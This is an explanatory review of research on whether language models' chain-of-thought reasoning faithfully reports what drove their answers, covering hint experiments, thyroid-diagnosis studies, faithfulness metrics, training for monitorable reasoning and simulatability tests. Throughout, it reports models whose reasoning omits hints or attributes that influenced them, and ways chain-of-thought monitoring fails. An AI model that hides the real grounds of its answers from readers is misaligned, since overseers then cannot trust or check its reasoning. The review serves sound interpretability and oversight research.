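A researcher can calculate the reasoning effect without reading the reasoning, but its faithfulness depends on its content. Following earlier work, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation matches the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process in full, so researchers usually test one influence at a time. They change something in the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

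### Four combinations

Reasoning may raise the success rate or not, and it may report what drove the answer or not. All four combinations occur.

- Reasoning can help and be faithful. In Kudo and colleagues' single-digit arithmetic problems, the models most likely took their answers from the values they had written down.
- It can help and be unfaithful. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found thyroid cases that a small model almost never diagnosed correctly without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced many of its correct diagnoses, but the reasoning hardly ever gave it as a reason.
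- It can be faithful without helping. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added a suggested answer to difficult science questions. In some cases, the model QwQ-32B acknowledged that it had relied on the suggestion, but the suggested answer already had a high probability before the reasoning began.
- It can do neither. In other cases in the same study, reasoning models left the suggestion out of their reasoning, and the suggested answer again had a high probability from the start.

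Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked these probabilities by making the model answer after each step of its reasoning. In some small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, the suggested answer became more likely as the model wrote, although the text never acknowledged the suggestion. Their text clearly influenced the answer but did not improve it, because the suggestion was a randomly chosen option and usually wrong.

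### Experiments with hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that these features influenced models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

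Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and a case counted as influenced if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied widely by type of hint.

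| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, a combination of keyword rules and three other models gave a rate of 98.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 68.3%. These percentages are therefore hard to compare across studies, but every study found influences that the reasoning did not mention.

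Acknowledgements also tend to appear only in the reasoning, so someone who reads just the final response would miss them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning but not in the final response, and 11.8% had none in either.

A hint can also improve the answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only misleading hints may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge helpful influences.

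### When a missing hint means less than it seems

Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network combines more influences than any readable text can list.

One study tested three small models on three sets of multi-step questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. Replacing this reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So reasoning that left out the hint often still affected the answer.

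In another test, they gave the model the original question without the hint, along with reasoning it had written when the hint was present. This measures the hint's indirect effect, the part that acts through the written reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the hinted answer became more likely for all three models on all three sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

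So a hint can influence the answer through text that never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava count this in the text's favour, because the reasoning was a real part of how the model reached its answer. But the text doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer, since it gives no sign that a professor's opinion was involved.

They also sampled many chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3 4B with 16 chains. It barely rose when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the model could report the hint but often didn't. However, if every chain had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention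 it about 90% of the time. A user normally sees only one chain, which would then leave out the hint in about seven cases out of eight.

Their automatic judge also detected mentions unreliably, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The objection does show that a fair test needs a rule for deciding which influences the text should report. The text should mention a factor that regularly changes the answer, but it may not need to mention one that tips a single close decision.

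### From needed reasoning to revealing reasoning

Hint experiments mostly use questions that a model can answer without written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures in those experiments, and that reasoning becomes a reliable guide when the model needs it to reach the answer. Their argument has several steps, each of which can fail.

- If the model almost never gives an answer without reasoning, it had not settled on that answer before it began to write. This is plausible, but not certain. On the anachronism questions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly in advance, yet the model did worse when it had to answer at once.
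- The answer must then depend on the written words. But the model may partly need the extra forward passes, since filler tokens alone raise some models' accuracy.
- Everything that influenced the answer must have acted through those words. This does not follow. A model may need written steps to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age directly from the prompt when it gives the diagnosis.
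- An influence that acts through the words must be recognisable in them. Zaman and Srivastava's unmentioned hints are a counterexample.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues replace the division into needed and unneeded reasoning with four levels. They define each level for a particular answer and a particular influence on it, such as a patient's age.

| Level | What the model needs reasoning for | Medical example |
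|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can make the diagnosis at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert laboratory values, but can then allow for age in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the influence | Age slightly biases many steps of the needed reasoning and cannot act separately from them |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

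Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. Even at the strictest level, the model might write unrelated words during the forward passes it uses for age. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become a good guide at that level if m is large enough, but their experiments cover only levels 0 to 2.

They count reasoning as necessary for an answer if the correct diagnosis has a probability below 0.01 when the model's reply is made to begin with "The final answer is:". This condition is much stricter than a positive reasoning effect. When it holds and the model reaches the correct diagnosis in half of its runs with reasoning, the effect for that patient is at least 49 percentage points.

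### Counting influences that the text leaves out

The next step is to find out how often an attribute influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues remove the sentence that contains it and have the model reason again. Let p₁₁ be the probability of the correct diagnosis with the attribute in the prompt, and p₀₁ the probability without it, both with reasoning. The excess fraction, a quantity from epidemiology, is

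excess fraction = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose the model makes the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. The excess fraction is (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%, so sex influenced at least one in five correct answers. The formula is the same as the lower limit for the probability of necessity, with the patient's sex as the cause instead of the written reasoning.

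The share of cases in which the model relied on a piece of evidence can be much higher than the excess fraction. In an example from the paper, a laboratory value raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, so the excess fraction is 50%. But the model may have relied on the value every time it was available, including the half of cases in which other evidence would have been enough.

If the reasoning is faithful about an attribute, the share of correct answers in which it gives that attribute as a reason should be at least as large as the excess fraction. Bürger and colleagues divide that share by the excess fraction and cap the result at 1. If the excess fraction is 20% and the reasoning gives the attribute as a reason in 5% of correct answers, the score is 0.25.

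Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a set of patient records with 22 clinical attributes and ten thyroid conditions. They sampled up to 2,000 chains for each patient and each version of the prompt. They kept only attributes that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than eight percentage points in more than five patients with the same condition. Another model judged whether the reasoning used an attribute. Restating the attribute did not count, because models often begin by copying out the whole record.

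The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason, and both scores were close to zero. On another task with 48 possible diseases, the reasoning also mentioned the influence of age and sex far too rarely.

The attributes made correct diagnoses more common, so the model was using relevant evidence. But a doctor who reads the reasoning would still get an incomplete list of what the diagnosis was based on.

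Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the attributes affected the answer separately from the reasoning. They took chains the model had written without the attribute and found the point in each after which the model's most likely answer no longer changed. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning up to that point and the network's internal states for it fixed, and recorded the new answer probabilities. The direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

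The attributes therefore acted mostly during the reasoning, as level 2 requires, even though the text did not mention them. They may have changed what the model wrote, such as which laboratory value it discussed first. They may also have changed the internal states the network computed while writing. The experiment held both fixed, so it cannot separate these two possible effects.

### What the excess fraction assumes

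The excess fraction depends on the assumption that adding an attribute to the prompt does not make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis without using that attribute. If the model reaches the diagnosis in 40% of runs when the prompt omits the patient's sex, the assumption requires that it reach the diagnosis without using the patient's sex in at most 40% of runs when the prompt includes it.

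Bürger and colleagues also assume that an influence is important enough to mention if it is systematic and its effect is not tiny. They acknowledge that an attribute could repeatedly tip close decisions without being a main reason for any of them. The eight-point threshold makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The test of necessity depends on the prompt, as any no-reasoning baseline does, so some of the reasoning may have been less necessary than it appeared. This would weaken the claim that the reasoning was necessary, but the attributes would still have influenced the answers without appearing in the text as reasons.

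The method also can't show whether the attribute influenced any single response. If it influenced at least 19 of 100 correct answers, the experiment can't identify which ones. Rerunning the model once without the attribute doesn't solve this, because the answer may change by chance. Always picking the most likely token doesn't solve it either, because even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter one early word, and the rest of the reasoning may then develop differently. With random sampling, two responses written with the attribute could contain identical reasoning, while their reruns without it give different answers, so this test would label identical texts differently. Young's experiment compared one run with a hint to one run without it, so some of the cases it counted as influenced may be chance changes.

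The excess fraction also cannot show that an attribute had no influence. A model that listed every attribute as a reason would get a perfect score, even if most of them had little influence.

### Accuracy posing as faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness directly by comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning. They calculated the share of questions on which the two answers matched and interpreted a high share as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. In the models they tested, the share was lowest at 13 billion parameters and rose again for larger models, which suggested that the most capable models were less faithful.

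High accuracy alone raises this score. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly with reasoning and a fraction *b* without it, its two sets of answers must match on at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. Accuracy was 96% in both conditions on Lanham and colleagues' school science questions, so at least 92% of the answers had to match, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

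A weak model can also score high if it favours a particular letter regardless of the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found this bias in some small models. They corrected for it by dividing the score by how often the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are randomly shuffled.

A model that always picks A gives the same letter with and without reasoning, and also when the options are reordered. Both rates are 100%, so its corrected score is 1. A strong model picks the correct option wherever it moves, so with four options its letter stays the same only about a quarter of the time. If its answers with and without reasoning agree on 90% of questions, its corrected score is 90% divided by 25%, or about 3.6.

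Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score across models and tests before the correction, and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness. If it were a good one, a model's success on a task would count as evidence that its reasoning is unfaithful. Part of the strong correlation follows from the correction itself, which divides by a number that is smaller for accurate models because they follow the content of the options. But the uncorrected score is no better as a measure of faithfulness, because it mixes accuracy with a preference for certain letters.

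Jia and colleagues give an example in which this kind of comparison ranks two models in the wrong order. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed the answer probabilities less in Qwen3-8B, so by this measure it depended less on its reasoning. Measures based on how sensitive the answer is to each token ranked the models as expected, but with only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time.

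Tests that remove or shorten the reasoning are still used, however. *CASE* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found two of Lanham and colleagues' tests, filler and truncation, to be among the most reliable measures of faithfulness. Other methods also have problems. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent study found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also substantially change the scores from Tutek and colleagues' method. Some of the changed answers may therefore be a side effect of altering the network.

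A newer measure in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct, so it avoids the problem that Bentham and colleagues found. But the part of the measure that concerns the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A comparison between models would therefore still have to account for how certain each one is.

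### Training for informative reasoning

If dependence on the text and faithfulness differ, training that increases one may not increase the other. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that is more informative about their own output. They measured this with mutual information, which here is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), introduced the measure for this purpose.

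For each prompt, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | prompt, zᵢ) − log (average of P(oᵢ | prompt, z) over all n chains)]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three other chains. The average over the four chains is 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.10. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the bracket is zero.

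This reward compares one chain with others, not with an immediate answer. If a model needs its reasoning to solve the raspberry problem but every chain leads to the same output, the reward is zero, even though the reasoning effect may be large. A chain can also earn a high reward by stating a different answer from the others, without giving any reason for that answer.

The training improved several results. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning on science questions. A judge model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how completely and clearly it covered the steps to the answer, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. With another model, automatic readers predicted from partial reasoning whether a response would be safe. The new training raised their accuracy, averaged over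 safe and unsafe responses, by 3 to 11 percentage points on three benchmarks.

Some of the gains came from changes in behaviour. In a programming experiment, the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 11% to 49%, mainly because the model wrote different reasoning that led to correct programs, not because it described the same faulty programs more openly.

To find out whether answers also depended more on the text, Anwar and colleagues used a method from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). The model continues many times from successive points in a chain, to find passages that clearly change the probability of the chain's final answer. A reader often can't identify these passages. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences each mentioned a possible mistake. One had no effect on the probability of the answer, while the other raised it from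 about 52% to 94%.

Anwar and colleagues counted a passage as consequential if it very likely changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows results before and after training. For the science questions, the results are from the version that allowed the larger change in behaviour.

| Test | Chains with a consequential passage | Frequency of such passages | Sentences per chain |
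|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical judgements | 15 → 18% | 7.3 → 4.3% | 33 → 61 |
| Ethical judgements with a suggested answer | 24 → 32% | 8.6 → 5.9% | 35 → 78 |
| Science questions | 42 → 45% | 29.0 → 27.7% | 71 → 115 |
| Science questions, shortened reasoning | 37 → 42% | 26.4 → 30.7% | 24 → 35 |

More chains had at least one consequential passage after training, but the 95% intervals overlap in every row. The chains also became longer, which gives each more chances to contain such a passage. Only the model with shortened reasoning had more consequential passages relative to length. There is therefore only modest evidence that answers came to depend more on the text. Like other resampling methods, this method can also miss necessary steps that the model would write in every continuation.

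Jia and colleagues found a clearer link between dependence and acknowledgement. They changed reinforcement learning so that only the reasoning tokens directly shaped the update to the network. They trained one model this way and another in the usual way on math problems without hints, then tested both with wrong hints. Both models followed the hints about equally often. The model trained in the usual way acknowledged the hints less and less as training went on, while the other acknowledged them at a stable rate and its answers became more sensitive to its reasoning. This suggests that dependence and acknowledgement can improve together, at least for a hint that is easy to name.

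Anwar and colleagues' results don't establish the same for their method. They wanted the text to be informative about what the model will do, not to be a complete account of the computation. Reasoning that clearly leads to one thyroid diagnosis can predict the output almost perfectly and still leave out the patient's sex, even if it affected the diagnosis. In their test with a suggested answer, the share of chains with a consequential passage rose from 24% to 32%, while the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before. That share measures how much the text changes the answer, not whether the text acknowledges the suggestion.

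## Why helpful reasoning need not be a good explanation

Someone who reads a model's reasoning to learn from it or check it needs a good explanation. The steps should be correct, and the reader should be able to follow them without filling gaps. The text should also help the reader do something afterwards, such as solve a similar problem, find a mistake or predict the model's next answer. A text can have one of these qualities without the others.

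The reasoning effect measures none of this, so a flawless explanation can have no effect and a bad one can have a large effect.

### Flawless steps that change nothing

Suppose a model always answers "yes" when asked, without writing any reasoning first, whether the square root of 2 is irrational. Writing a clear proof before the answer can't improve its accuracy, which is already 100%, but a student could still learn from the proof.

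*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a less extreme case by comparing GPT-3.5's accuracy after three kinds of reasoning: its own, reference reasoning in which every step was correct, and its own with the numbers replaced at random.

| Task | Own reasoning | Correct reasoning | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding six- and nine-digit numbers | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
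| Multiplying two- and three-digit numbers | 45.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 74.2% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

For addition, the quality of the steps made no significant difference. Even when the steps were flawless, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the sums wrong. The perfect score on the word problems is probably partly due to answer leakage. All three columns include reasoning, so the table compares better text with worse text and doesn't show the reasoning effect. GPT-3.5 might still have gotten more sums wrong without any reasoning text.

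In another test, Bao and colleagues kept the correct addition steps but added to the prompt a suggested sum with one wrong digit. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.8%, even though a reader checking the steps would have found no errors in them.

### Right answers after wrong steps

The opposite mismatch was common in the same addition problems. Bao and colleagues report that more than 60% of GPT-3.5's incorrect chains and 74% of GPT-4's still led to the correct sum. They found no such mismatches in the GSM8K responses they checked by hand. For addition, they used software that compared each chain with a standard set of equations and may have marked some valid but unusual methods as wrong.

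It is hard to say exactly when a reasoning step written in natural language is wrong. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by using mazes. A standard search program called A\* explores a maze square by square, always continuing from the square that seems to lie on the shortest route. Its log lists each square it visits, with the distance covered so far and an estimate of the distance left. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its log followed by the correct route. They trained other models on the same mazes and routes, but gave each maze the log of a different one. A program then checked every operation in the logs that the models wrote for new mazes.

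| Training data | Correct routes | Valid logs among correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct log, then route | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Log of another maze, then route | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The model trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid search of the maze it was solving, but it found slightly more correct routes than the model trained on correct logs. On a second type of maze, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the other model.

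The models were then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct routes. For the model first trained on correct logs of the second type of maze, the success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single wrong operation makes a log invalid, and logs often run to thousands of tokens, so many of the invalid logs may still have been mostly right. Even so, the training improved the answers and made the text less reliable as an account of a search.

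These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they include the effects of whatever each model learned from its training data. They don't show how much accuracy one model would lose if it had to answer immediately. The shuffled logs may have helped in the same way as filler tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of shuffled logs in a smaller training set. Including a few shuffled logs lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as their share approached 100%. They infer that consistency among the logs matters more than correctness.

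Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with ordinary language models. In one set of questions, the model must use a list of dated facts to work out where a person worked while also employed somewhere else. The correct reasoning states how the two periods relate and quotes the relevant fact, while the wrong reasoning states a different relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. The training data always gives the correct answer, even when the reasoning is wrong.

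| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3% | 44.7% | 82.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 52.9% | 39.6% | 82.0% |
| Wrong reasoning | 63.9% | 45.6% | 79.3% |

Training on wrong reasoning gave better results than training on correct reasoning in the two small models and worse results in the larger one. But correct reasoning did not beat training on answers alone in any of the three, so it had little benefit for wrong reasoning to reproduce. Stronger evidence comes from a set of questions that people typed into Bing. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3.4% of them correctly after training on answers alone, 20.3% after training on wrong reasoning and 26.3% after training on correct reasoning. Wrong reasoning produced about three quarters of the gain that correct reasoning did. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, wrong reasoning lowered the score on the same questions.

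### Text that is hard to follow

Correct reasoning can also be a poor explanation if it is long, repetitive or full of gaps. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning for the questions about employers. Each person saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Kind of reasoning | Helped me understand the model's conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
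| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written from that reasoning | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short correct reasoning built by rules | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four models on each kind of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which people found hardest to follow, gave the highest accuracy in three of the four. The short correct reasoning, which people rated highest, gave the lowest. A developer who chose training data by the trained model's accuracy would therefore have chosen the hardest reasoning to follow for three of the four models.

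Ratings are a weak measure of explanation quality because people can feel that they understand a text without being able to use it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 902 ratings of short explanations for *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. The best predictor of a high rating was whether an observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Ratings had no clear relationship with whether the explanation helped an observer predict the model's answer.

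*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful a model's written reasoning is to weaker models. The reasoning came from 12 open-weight models working on competition math, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. Two small models received progressively longer excerpts from the start of each chain of reasoning and had to finish the problem. The score is their average accuracy across all the excerpts, so reasoning that becomes useful early scores higher. This is close to measuring a reasoning effect for a reader other than the model that wrote the text.

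GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to the small models. A strong model can leave out steps that a weaker one needs. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third, so the general pattern is less clear. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, while the overall ranks of the 12 models give only about −0.17. With so few models, chance could easily produce either figure.

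Some chains mention the correct answer early, which would help a small model without explaining anything. When the researchers left out every piece that already contained the answer, the ranking stayed similar, correlating with the original at 0.84 on average.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well with these small models and poorly with Bhambri and colleagues' human readers. The tasks differed, but clarity probably depends on the reader too. Repetition that tires a person may give a small model several chances to pick up the same step. A score from one kind of reader may therefore not apply to another.

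### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the model's answer to the same question, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader predicts its answer to a changed version of it.

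Forward simulation has an obvious weakness. An explanation that ends with "so the answer is B" makes the prediction trivial. Hase and colleagues corrected for this with a language model as the observer. For each explanation, they recorded whether the observer predicted the answer correctly from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The gain from one explanation is

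gain = correct(question and explanation) − correct(question alone)

where "correct" is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the explanation alone was enough, it counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, however many explanations each contains:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain of leaking explanations + mean gain of the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and the other 20 are confusing. From the questions alone, the observer predicts 60% of the answers correctly in both groups. The leaking explanations raise this to 100%, a gain of 40 points, and the confusing ones lower it to 50%, a loss of 10 points. The average gain across all 100 explanations is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points.

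The correction reversed a ranking in Hase and colleagues' results. On questions of everyday knowledge, the observer predicted 92.3% of answers correctly with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people. The correction limits the influence of leaking explanations but doesn't remove it. In the example, the leaking explanations' gain of 40 points comes entirely from answers the observer could have read directly from the explanation.

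Counterfactual simulation deals with the problem more directly, because the answer to the original question doesn't settle the answer to a changed one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B explained a short program. The program multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down and adds a number called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. If the names misled the model, changing them should prevent the error. When the numbers were called "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

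An explanation that gives the names as the cause would let a reader predict this change, even though the reasoning it describes is bad. Simulatability measures how well a reader comes to understand the model's behaviour, not whether the reader learns to solve the problem correctly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model decides from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first model's decision for a similar patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in the second model's accuracy that is achieved with the explanations, calculated in the same way as the share of failures that reasoning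 rescues. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Using the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations they wrote for users led to the same conclusion.

Much of this gain, which Mayne and colleagues treat as a measure of faithfulness, doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, so the substitutes kept about nine tenths of it. Apparently, the reader mostly needs a sensible account of why someone might give an answer.

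Explanations that improve predictions on average can also mislead in individual cases. For about 6% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all five reader models made the wrong prediction after reading it. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so an explanation that was clear and easy to apply led to the wrong prediction.

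*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses only models as readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test that also includes human participants. It compares their predictions before and after they see the explanation, and records how hard they find the task.

### When the answer must rest on the evidence

Simulatability compares an observer's success, rather than the model's, with and without the text. A researcher can also measure the model's own success but define success differently. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 paper, does this for models that use tools such as a search program. It keeps the evidence the same in every condition and tests whether that evidence supports the final answer. It compares the results when the model reasons visibly with those when it answers directly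 or after edited reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may not support its correct answer because the model recalled that answer from training. The following invented results for 100 questions show how an answer's correctness can differ from whether the reasoning supports it.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported by the evidence | 50 | 42 |
| Correct but unsupported | 10 | 30 |
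| Wrong and unsupported | 40 | 28 |

With reasoning, correct answers rise from 60 to 72, an effect of +12 points on correctness, but the effect on support is −8 points. Reasoning would be worthwhile for a quiz player but harmful for a lawyer who has to cite a document for every claim.

Published results show a similar split between answering correctly and avoiding false answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models' answers to factual questions with reasoning mode on and off. For most models, reasoning raised accuracy and reduced hallucinations, meaning false answers that the model presents as fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more accurate, by 9.8% on one set of questions and 15.9% on another, but it hallucinated more. Without reasoning, it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions, so it had fewer chances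 to give a false answer.

Suppose such a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning, gets 17 wrong and declines to answer 58. With reasoning, it gets 35 right and 40 wrong and declines 25. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. But if each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the model's score falls from 8 to −5.
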